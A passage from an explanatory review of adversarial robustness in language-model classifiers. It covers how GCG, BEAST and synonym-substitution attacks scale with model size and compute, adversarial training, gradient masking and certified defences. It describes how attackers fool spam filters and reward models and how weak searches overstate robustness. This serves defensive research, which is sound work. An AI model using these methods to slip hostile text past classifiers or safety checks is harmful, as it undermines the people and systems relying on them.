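Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the compute spent on the attack, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success, so doubling the compute multiplies the odds by 2ᵃ. Suppose the attack succeeds 10% of the time, or odds of 1 to 9. If a = 1, doubling the compute raises the success rate to 18%, and doubling it again raises it to 31%. If a = 0.5, the same two doublings raise it only to 14% and then 18%.

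A larger model takes more compute to attack simply because each run of the model takes more. To allow for this, Howe and colleagues express the attacker's compute as a share of the compute used to pretrain the model. For Pythia, attack compute and pretraining compute both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so ten iterations of an attack use about the same share at every size. One millionth of the pretraining compute is about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations for the smallest Pythia model and 2.1 × 10¹⁶ for the largest, or 1,500 times as many.

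Measured this way, larger models were usually harder to attack, and extra compute often helped the attacker less against them. On IMDB, Spam, Helpful and Harmless, the slope a generally fell as Pythia models got larger, but on PasswordMatch and WordLength, size made little difference. With BEAST on Spam, however, extra compute helped more against larger models in both the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Larger Pythia models also took more iterations to attack, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took a similar number.

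The smooth gains may not carry over to synonym attacks. GCG can keep revising its ten tokens, whereas a greedy synonym attack stops after trying the permitted replacements for every word. Li and colleagues found that allowing more than about 50 candidate synonyms per word did little further damage.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* warns that small attack budgets can also make a model look more robust than it is. Its attacks on reward models edit a bad chatbot answer until the model scores it above a good one. The attacker may take up to 512 steps and test 256 altered texts at each, for a maximum of 131,072. With that budget, the gradient-guided attack succeeded 95% of the time against an undefended model with 3 billion parameters. Success rates this high make it hard to tell models apart, so the paper also reports the average number of steps, counting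 a failed attack as 512.

The attacker's budget may explain why two studies seem to disagree about typos. Dubrovsky and colleagues found that DeepWordBug, which changes single characters, generally reduced the accuracy of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters less than BAE's word replacements did. They concluded that modern models cope fairly well with typos. Against the reward model, simple edits such as typos and repeated words succeeded 93% of the time, but they took an average of 98 steps, compared with 49 for replacements proposed by a masked language model. Each typo may have less effect than a word replacement, so an attacker needs a large budget to succeed with typos. But the two studies use different models and tasks, so the budget is only part of the explanation.

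### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers to resist GCG. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples using the current model and added the attacked texts to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, a mix of attacked texts from the pool and clean ones. The number of attacked texts in the mix rose from 200 in the first round to 800 in the fourth and later rounds. When choosing from the pool, they favoured recent attacks and those that caused a high loss.

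A fixed attack soon stops working against a model that trains on it, so the researchers gradually strengthened the attack from 8 to 64 iterations. They gave smaller models more rounds to keep the total compute similar, ranging from 5 rounds for the largest Pythia model to 60 for the smallest.

Adversarial training protected models more reliably than increasing their size did. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further training brought the rate below 5% for models of all sizes. This drop is much larger than the one Ebrahimi and colleagues achieved with HotFlip. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

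Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round required more. In the 2024 version, Howe and colleagues found that a Pythia model with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds than one with 44.7 million after four. The training set started with 2,000 clean examples and grew by 200 attacked ones per round, so the smaller model saw 21,600 examples in total and the larger one 9,200. Multiplying these totals by the parameter counts gives about 8% less training compute for the smaller model.

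The two versions report different effects of more training. In the 2024 version, larger models appeared to settle at a lower attack success rate, so a small model could not catch up by training for longer. The 2025 version by Howe and colleagues, which covers larger models, finds that all sizes improved at similar rates. Models that were more robust at the start kept their advantage but did not extend it.

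A little adversarial training made the attack much less successful. Before adversarial training, an attack on Spam that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about 50% of the time. After adversarial training with 0.001% of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

### Protection against attacks the model has not seen

A defence is much less useful if it works only against the attack used in training. Howe and colleagues tested several changes:

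- **A longer attack.** Models trained against up to 64 iterations of GCG also resisted 128 iterations better, at every size.
- **A different method.** Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes from BEAST, the weaker attack.
- **Tokens inserted 90% of the way through the text.** Large Pythia models kept most of their protection on Spam, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving.
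- **Tokens added at the start.** No size of Pythia was reliably protected. The researchers ran this test with only one seed because it takes much more computation.

The third result depends on the task as well as on model size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, was robust to inserted tokens on Spam but not on the harder Harmless task.

Howe and colleagues reported opposite results in the two versions of their paper when they trained models on random additions and then tested them with GCG. In the 2024 version, GCG's success rate fell below 25% for models with more than 100 million parameters but stayed near 70% for smaller ones. In the 2025 version, small models benefited more, with GCG's success rate against them falling from above 95% to below 75%.

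The results may differ mainly because the earlier test used 10 iterations of GCG, while the later version reports tests with 128. Simple training might be enough for a large model to resist a short attack but not a long one. The later models had also trained on ten times as many clean examples before the first attack. Either way, the result is weak evidence for a general rule about how size affects this kind of transfer.

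*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* includes an attack closer to word substitution, in which a masked language model proposes words that fit the context. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the 3-billion-parameter reward model after different kinds of training, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Training | Typos and similar edits | Gradient-guided tokens | Words from a masked language model |
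|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Typos and similar edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
| Gradient-guided tokens | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
| Small shifts of the embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) |
| All four combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

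Training against gradient-guided tokens cut the success rate of that attack by 27 percentage points, but it cut the success rate of attacks using words from the masked language model by only 2 points. The model still gained some protection, because the attacker needed about 55% more steps. Combining all four methods raised that increase to about 70%.

The attacker could make hundreds of these replacements, still with no limit on how far they changed the meaning. A model with the same training might do better if the attacker could only replace a few words with true synonyms, but neither this paper nor the study by Howe and colleagues tests that.

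### Attack and defence budgets

Howe and colleagues also asked whether a defender can keep up with an attacker when both have more compute. They estimated how much compute an attacker needs per text to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope s of the line corresponds to

A = c · Dˢ

where A is the attack compute, D is the compute spent on adversarial training and c is a constant for each model. If s = 1, doubling the defence budget forces the attacker to double theirs. If s = 0.5, a defender who spends four times as much forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. A defender who spends 100 times as much raises the attacker's cost by a factor of ten.

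The slope was below 1 for every Pythia size on Spam, so at a fixed model size an attacker can keep a 2% success rate while increasing compute more slowly than the defender. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

Even with a slope below 1, an attacker may need more compute overall than the defender, depending on c and on how many texts the attacker wants to alter. The defender runs adversarial training once, whereas the attacker has to run the attack again for each text. Someone who needs to get a single email past a spam filter only has to consider the compute per text, but someone with a million emails needs far more in total.

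For a given defence budget, the attacker needed more compute against larger models. Howe and colleagues predict that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model could eventually take more compute than defending it. The forecast depends on increasing model size along with adversarial training, because a defender who only adds training to a model of fixed size would still fall behind the attacker.

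Part of this shift occurs because larger models take more compute to run. Suppose a model ten times as large is as easy to fool after the same number of training rounds and attack iterations. The attacker and defender then each need ten times as much compute for the same result. With a slope of 0.5, the compute the attacker needs at a fixed defence budget rises by a factor of about 3.2, even though the larger model is no more robust.

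Measuring both budgets as shares of pretraining compute cancels this effect for Pythia. Howe and colleagues did this after light adversarial training and found that the larger models were still harder to attack, so the compute needed to run the models doesn't explain the whole shift.

Better attack or defence methods could also change the forecast. Howe and colleagues note that GCG is an inefficient way to produce training examples, and that methods that alter a model's internal vectors directly could reduce the compute needed for defence. Stronger attacks would increase it. Howe and colleagues measured the slopes only for added tokens, so the balance between attack and defence could be different for synonym replacement, where the attacker has far fewer options.

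## Why can a more accurate model be no harder to attack?

Clean accuracy depends on how a model classifies texts as people wrote them, while robustness depends on the worst allowed rewording of each text. If m(x) is the model's margin on text x, then

clean accuracy = share of texts with m(x) > 0

robust accuracy = share of texts with m(x′) > 0 for every allowed version x′

A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms for each word has 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 billion billion. A single version with a negative margin makes the model vulnerable on that sentence, even if it classifies all the others correctly.

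An invented example shows how one model can be more accurate than another but no harder to attack. It assumes that every text a model classifies correctly has the margin given below, and that the attacker always finds the most damaging replacement.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Margin | 2 | 3 |
| Most that one replacement can take off the margin | 0.5 | 1.0 |
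| Replacements needed to use up the margin | 4 | 3 |

If the attacker can change three words, the small model keeps all its correct answers and the larger model loses all of its own. The larger model is right more often and by a wider margin, but each replacement reduces its margin by twice as much. How hard a model is to fool depends on its margin divided by the reduction per replacement, much as DeepFool divides the margin by the length of the margin's gradient. Doubling all of a model's scores would double both numbers, so the model would be just as easy to fool.

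Several factors could explain why this ratio, or the measured success rate, might not improve with size. Researchers have not properly tested any of them on T5 or OPT.

### Accuracy reaches a ceiling

Clean accuracy depends only on whether each example's margin is above zero, so it can stop rising while margins continue to change. This probably happened on DBpedia, where the attack success rate (ASR) against T5 more than halved between 770 million and 11 billion parameters with no change in clean accuracy.

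Robustness can also change at a fixed model size with almost no change in accuracy. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a classifier related to BERT, on single sentences from film reviews. In one version they divided the model's class scores by a temperature of 200 during training, so the scores had to be further apart to reach the same loss. Clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.6%, but accuracy under PWWS, the greedy synonym attack, rose from 21.4% to 31.5%.

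Raina and colleagues attribute the gain to the wider gaps between scores. Wider gaps would not help if the damage from each replacement grew in proportion, so the training must also have increased the gaps relative to that damage.

On SST-2, T5's clean accuracy rose by almost six percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack still succeeded about as often. A ceiling effect can hide improvements in robustness, but it does not explain this result.

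To test the explanation, researchers could try every single-word replacement in each text and divide the original margin by the largest drop in margin. This needs no gradients. If the explanation is right, T5-770m and T5-11b should have clearly different ratios on DBpedia. If their ratios are the same, something other than the margins caused the drop in ASR.

### Larger models give the attacker better gradients

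Yang and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that on SST-2 and MRPC the attack picks more precise and more influential words when it uses a larger model's gradients. A larger model could then be more robust to rewording in general and still lose as many correct answers under this attack as a smaller one.

Most of the existing evidence is against this explanation. If gradients guided the attack better in larger models, it should need to replace fewer words, but on SST-2 the share of words it replaced rose as T5 grew. On MRPC the share did fall between 770 million and 11 billion parameters, as the explanation predicts. In the experiments on GPT-2, the advantage of gradient-guided tokens over random ones did not grow with model size, although those models were small and the task was predicting text. The explanation also does not account for why gradients would become more useful on SST-2 and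 MRPC but not on AG News.

Researchers could settle much of this by running a random control at every model size, replacing the same number of words in each attacked sentence with random synonyms from the same candidate sets. Suppose the guided attack flips 75% of answers at both sizes. If random synonyms flip 30% of the small model's answers but only 15% of the large model's, then the large model is more robust to synonym changes, and the guided attack hides this improvement by choosing words more effectively against it. If random synonyms flip 30% at both sizes, there is no hidden improvement and the explanation fails.

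### Some texts depend on one word

Many short reviews convey their sentiment in only one or two words. In the airline sentence from *CluCERT*, changing "thoughtful" to "polite" flips the label. If the rest of the sentence has no evidence of sentiment, even a larger model can resist the attack only by treating both words alike, even though "polite" is arguably fainter praise.

*CluCERT* also estimates how many words an attacker could change without affecting the label GPT-3.5 gives. The average is 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News. The paper suggests that SST-2 scores lower because its texts are short and depend on a few emotional words. Length alone could account for the difference, since texts average 20 words on SST-2 and 44 on AG News, and about 8% of the words could be changed in both datasets. These percentages are rough because the method first shortens each text to its most important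 words.

Neither figure shows the effect of model size. To measure it, researchers could blank each word in turn at every size of T5 and record the share of the margin lost when the most important word is blanked. If that share falls steadily on SST-2 as the models get larger while the ASR stays high, something other than dependence on single words keeps the larger models vulnerable.

### Tasks differ in more than one way

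AG News and DBpedia, where T5 improved most, have more classes than the other datasets and longer texts than SST-2. They may also offer fewer useful synonyms. A report on a football match usually contains several words that indicate the topic, and some of them, such as team names, have no synonyms.

The number of classes is probably not the main factor. Raina and colleagues attacked DeBERTa on three datasets, and their accuracies imply these success rates:

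| Dataset | Classes | ASR, TextFooler | ASR, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 2 | 80% | 77% |
| AG News | 4 | 66% | 55% |
| Emotions in tweets | 6 | 94% | 87% |

The task with the most classes, classifying emotions in tweets, was the easiest to attack. Tweets are short, and an emotion such as joy or anger may well depend on one word. That would fit the previous explanation better.

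Every model is given the same tasks, so differences between tasks can explain a trend with size only if they affect large and small models differently. For example, a larger model might learn to combine several clues about a news topic, but a one-line review doesn't contain several clues to combine.

Researchers could test this by making AG News more like SST-2, one feature at a time. They could merge the four topics into two and retrain every T5, cut the items to 20 words, or give every word the same number of candidates. If the ASR still falls as steeply with model size after all three changes, these features do not explain the difference between the datasets.

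### Fine-tuning adds noise

Yang and colleagues report one trained model per size, so an unlucky run could look like an effect of size. The DeBERTa experiments give an idea of this noise in ordinary fine-tuning. Over three random seeds, accuracy under attack had a spread of 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points on film-review sentences and up to 3 points on the other two datasets. T5's ASR on SST-2 rose by far more, 21 points, between 60 million and 770 million parameters.

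Ordinary noise therefore seems too small to explain the largest swings, but variation from the choice of pretraining checkpoint or from flawed training could be larger. Howe and colleagues found that the choice of checkpoint mattered as much as a tenfold increase in size. Training can also go wrong in ways that clean accuracy does not reveal. For one kind of adversarial training, Raina and colleagues report an average accuracy under PWWS of 51% with a spread of 21 points. After they corrected for the models' overconfidence, the average was 28% and the spread only 2 points, so most of the variation had come from differences in confidence rather than in how easy the models were to fool.

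Fine-tuning models of each size with five or more random seeds would test the explanation directly. If the results for neighbouring sizes overlap, they would not be evidence of a trend.

### When a low success rate means a weak attack

It is also a mistake to call a model robust when an attack failed only because it searched badly. One cause of a bad search is gradient masking, which can result from a model's overconfidence even when nobody intended it.

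Most attacks look for replacements that lower the probability of the correct label. If a two-class model scores the correct label 4 points above the other, it gives that label a probability of 98.2%. A replacement that cuts this margin to 3 lowers the probability to 95.3%, so the attacker can see that it helped. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves the model's labels unchanged, but the same replacement now cuts the margin from 40 to 30, and a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds both probabilities to exactly 1. The attacker sees no change and has no reason to keep the replacement.

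Something similar happens to gradients. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −(1 − p) · ∇m

where p is the probability of the correct label. The factor (1 − p) is the same for every word in the text, so shrinking it does not change which word has the longest gradient. But once the margin exceeds about 17, the computer rounds the factor to zero. Every word then has a gradient of zero, and the attack chooses blindly. With 16-bit numbers, this can start at a margin of about 8.

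Raina and colleagues measured the effect with attacks that use probabilities, not gradients. They scaled up the scores of a trained DeBERTa, and also trained DeBERTa with two methods that cause overconfidence as a side effect. The first rescales every training update to the same length. The second, DDi, is an adversarial training method from image research that includes this rescaling.

| Version of DeBERTa | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PWWS | Accuracy under PWWS, temperature adjusted |
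|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Same model with scaled-up scores | 89.0% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Training with rescaled updates | 88.6% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi adversarial training | 87.9% | 61.1% | 23.1% |

The scaled-up model gives exactly the same answers as the ordinary one, so it cannot be more robust, yet its accuracy under attack nearly tripled. On AG News it rose from 42% to 88%. DDi also seemed to triple the model's robustness, but almost all of the gain disappeared with the adjustment. A researcher could easily miss the problem by looking at average confidence, which on unaltered text was 97.1% for the ordinary model and 99.98% for the scaled-up one.

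To see why the attacks failed, Raina and colleagues compared each attack's ranking of words by importance in the two models. The correlation between rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical, averaged 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, so overconfidence had changed the rankings substantially.

All their models were encoders of about BERT's size, and they say that larger decoder-only models remain an open question. Nobody has published the confidence of the T5 and OPT models that Yang and colleagues attacked. If larger models were also more confident, masking could explain part of T5's improvement on AG News and DBpedia. It might also contribute to the attack's low success rates against OPT. Masking makes attacks fail, so it cannot explain why the attack still succeeded so often against large T5 models on SST-2.

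### How to check for masking

The easiest check is to adjust the temperature. The researcher divides the model's scores by a positive number T, picking the T that gives the correct labels of a validation set the highest probability. The researcher then attacks the adjusted model and tests the resulting texts on the original one. This is a fair test of the original model because dividing all scores by T never changes which label comes first.

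This adjustment worked for the overconfident models in the table. It worked less well for an underconfident model that gave both labels a probability of almost exactly 50%. That model's accuracy under PWWS rose from 25.2% to 27.6% after the adjustment. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which a different attack did the most damage. Using that temperature lowered the model's accuracy under PWWS to 20.9%, close to the ordinary model's. The direct search is much slower because it repeats the attack at every temperature it tries.

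Another check is to create altered texts with one model and try them on another. If they fool the second model more often than a direct attack on it does, the direct attack is probably searching badly. Under PWWS, texts that fooled the ordinary DeBERTa reduced the DDi model's accuracy to 50.0%, compared with 61.1% for a direct attack. This suggested masking but revealed only part of it, since accuracy under attack fell to 23.1% when the temperature was adjusted. For BAE, which takes its candidates from BERT, the transferred texts did less damage than the direct attack, so a transfer test can miss masking that is present.

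Researchers often suggest black-box attacks when they suspect that gradients are misleading, but the black-box attacks PWWS and TextFooler both failed against the overconfident models because they rely on probabilities. An attack that uses only labels would avoid this problem, because temperature does not affect labels. The label-only attack that fooled a Llama 2 model on almost 90% of review sentences is therefore a good candidate for a second test of OPT.

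More compute can also show that the search was weak. If the success rate is still rising when the compute budget runs out, as it often was with the added-token attacks on Pythia, the measured rate depends more on the budget than on the model. Extra compute helps less if the gradients are exactly zero, because they then give no information about which changes to try.

### What a certificate can prove

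A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but passing all these checks still would not prove that it is robust. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, note that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length and that researchers consider finding the worst one NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. An attack that fails may therefore have missed a substitution that would work.

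A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no allowed replacement changes the model's answer. Robust accuracy is at least the share of texts with a correct, certified answer, and at most the accuracy under attack.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, derive a certificate from limits on how steeply and how unevenly a model's output can change. If a replacement shifts the input by δ, the output F changes by at most

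|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ M(j) · |δ(j)| + ½ Σ H(j, k) · |δ(j)| · |δ(k)|

Here M(j) is the largest absolute value of the first derivative for input number j anywhere in the allowed range, and H(j, k) is the same for the second derivatives. The sums run over all the input numbers. For a model with a single input number, M = 0.8 and H = 0.5, a shift of 1 changes the output by at most 0.8 + 0.5/2 = 1.05. If the output is the margin and starts at 3, it stays at 1.95 or higher, so the answer cannot change. If it starts at 1, the bound only guarantees that it stays at −0.05 or higher, so the certificate fails, although the model may still be robust.

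The second term makes this bound looser. If the slope never exceeds 0.8, a shift of 1 cannot change the output by more than 0.8, whatever the second derivatives are. Limiting the second derivatives may still help during training, where the method penalises large values of both M and H.

The reported results also don't certify robustness. In their introduction, Bouri and colleagues claim a certified robust accuracy of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a ten-topic dataset. According to their experiments, this is the share of correct answers that survived an attack based on particle swarm optimisation. The classifier, a small CNN, labelled only 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, so under attack it would be right on about 57% of all texts.

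This makes the comparison with earlier defences doubtful. The best earlier method, GBM, limits only the first derivatives and scores 67.3% in the same test, apparently 23 points less than S-GBT. Most of S-GBT's figures under attack are higher than its clean accuracy, which is possible only if they leave out the texts it got wrong before the attack. Every earlier defence in the table has a lower accuracy under attack than clean accuracy, as one would expect if those figures covered all texts. If GBM's figure does cover all texts, GBM did better than S-GBT by about 10 points. If it covers only the texts GBM got right before the attack, GBM was right on about 49% of all texts under attack, and S-GBT did better by about 8 points.

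Bouri and colleagues test two small architectures, a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM with 64 hidden units, each at a single size. For the LSTM, they compute the second-derivative bounds only at the last step in each direction, so the bounds do not cover the whole network. They do not test transformers, the architecture behind BERT, T5, OPT and Llama. The method would be hard to scale up because H has an entry for every pair of input numbers. For an average news item in the 220-million-parameter T5, that is about 1.1 billion entries for each output.

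*CluCERT* applies to larger models because it needs only their answers. It randomly selects some words of a text to keep, replaces the others with synonyms, and repeats this 1,000 times. The final answer is the majority vote. If the attacker changes d of the text's n words and each version keeps s of them, the chance that a version keeps at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

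where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. With two classes, the answer is safe as long as the share of votes for it, minus γΔ, is above one half. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and stands for how stable the model's answers are when synonyms replace words.

For example, suppose a text has 20 words, each version keeps two of them, and one label gets at least 80% of the vote. Changing three words gives Δ = 0.28 and changing four gives 0.37, so with γ = 1 the certificate covers three changed words. With γ = 0.5 it covers seven. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on γ, which is an assumption about the model.

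Another weak point in the proof is its assumption that two texts with the same kept words produce the same altered version. The method replaces the other words with synonyms of the originals, so an attacker who changes one of those words can also change its replacement.

Even if the proof holds, the guarantee has 95% confidence and applies to the majority vote on a shortened text, not to a single answer from GPT-3.5. *CluCERT* certifies no other language model, and OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's size. Neither method provides a certified comparison of small and large models.

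### Does robustness cost accuracy?

A trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable if an attacker can turn two texts with different correct labels into the same text. Suppose "a decent film" is positive and "a passable film" is negative, and an attacker may change both to "an acceptable film". Whichever label the classifier gives the new text, one of the two attacks succeeds. If the substitution rules never allow such overlaps and every text has one correct label, a classifier can in principle be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Poor synonym lists can therefore create a trade-off that does not exist in the task itself.

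A trade-off can also arise from what a model learns. Suppose the exact choice of adjective predicts the label 95% of the time, while a cue that rewording doesn't change predicts it 85% of the time. If the model can use only one cue, training for clean accuracy favours the adjective. The model then scores 95% on ordinary text, but its accuracy might fall to nearly zero under attack, while a model that used the other cue would still score 85%.

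This argument applies to both images and text, but another common argument about images applies less well to text. An attacker can shift every pixel of an image slightly, and the effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so if each shift reduces the margin by 0.0001, the total reduction is about 15. An attacker who may replace only three or four words can't rely on many tiny effects adding up, and has to find replacements that each reduce the margin a lot.

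Defences designed for images also do not transfer directly to text. Adversarial training for images usually allows any shift up to a fixed length. In a text model, most such shifts move a word's vector to a point that matches no word. Dong and colleagues instead limit the shifted vector to mixtures of the word's vector and those of its synonyms, with a penalty that favours mixtures close to one real word. In their tests on an LSTM that classifies IMDB reviews, accuracy under a genetic attack was 1.0% with ordinary training, 20.1% with image-style shifts and 79.0% with mixtures of synonyms.

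In one of their tests, strengthening the penalty from 0 to 10 raised clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2% and accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%. Both improved because the training examples became more like real substitutions. At 15, clean accuracy fell to 81.2% while accuracy under PWWS rose to 78.3%, so some trade-off remained.

Other defences for small models also differ in how they affect clean accuracy. In the comparison by Bouri and colleagues, a CNN with ordinary training classified 89.7% of IMDB reviews correctly, but almost none under PWWS. An older certified method lowered clean accuracy to 81.7% and S-GBT lowered it to 79.4%, while GBM kept it at 90.2% and still reached 76.3% under attack. A model can therefore become much more robust without losing clean accuracy, at least against the attacks in that test.

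These comparisons are between training methods at a fixed model size. A larger model may learn cues that a small one cannot, so it might not face the same choice between cues. On AG News, T5 became both more accurate and harder to attack as it grew from 60 million to 770 million parameters.
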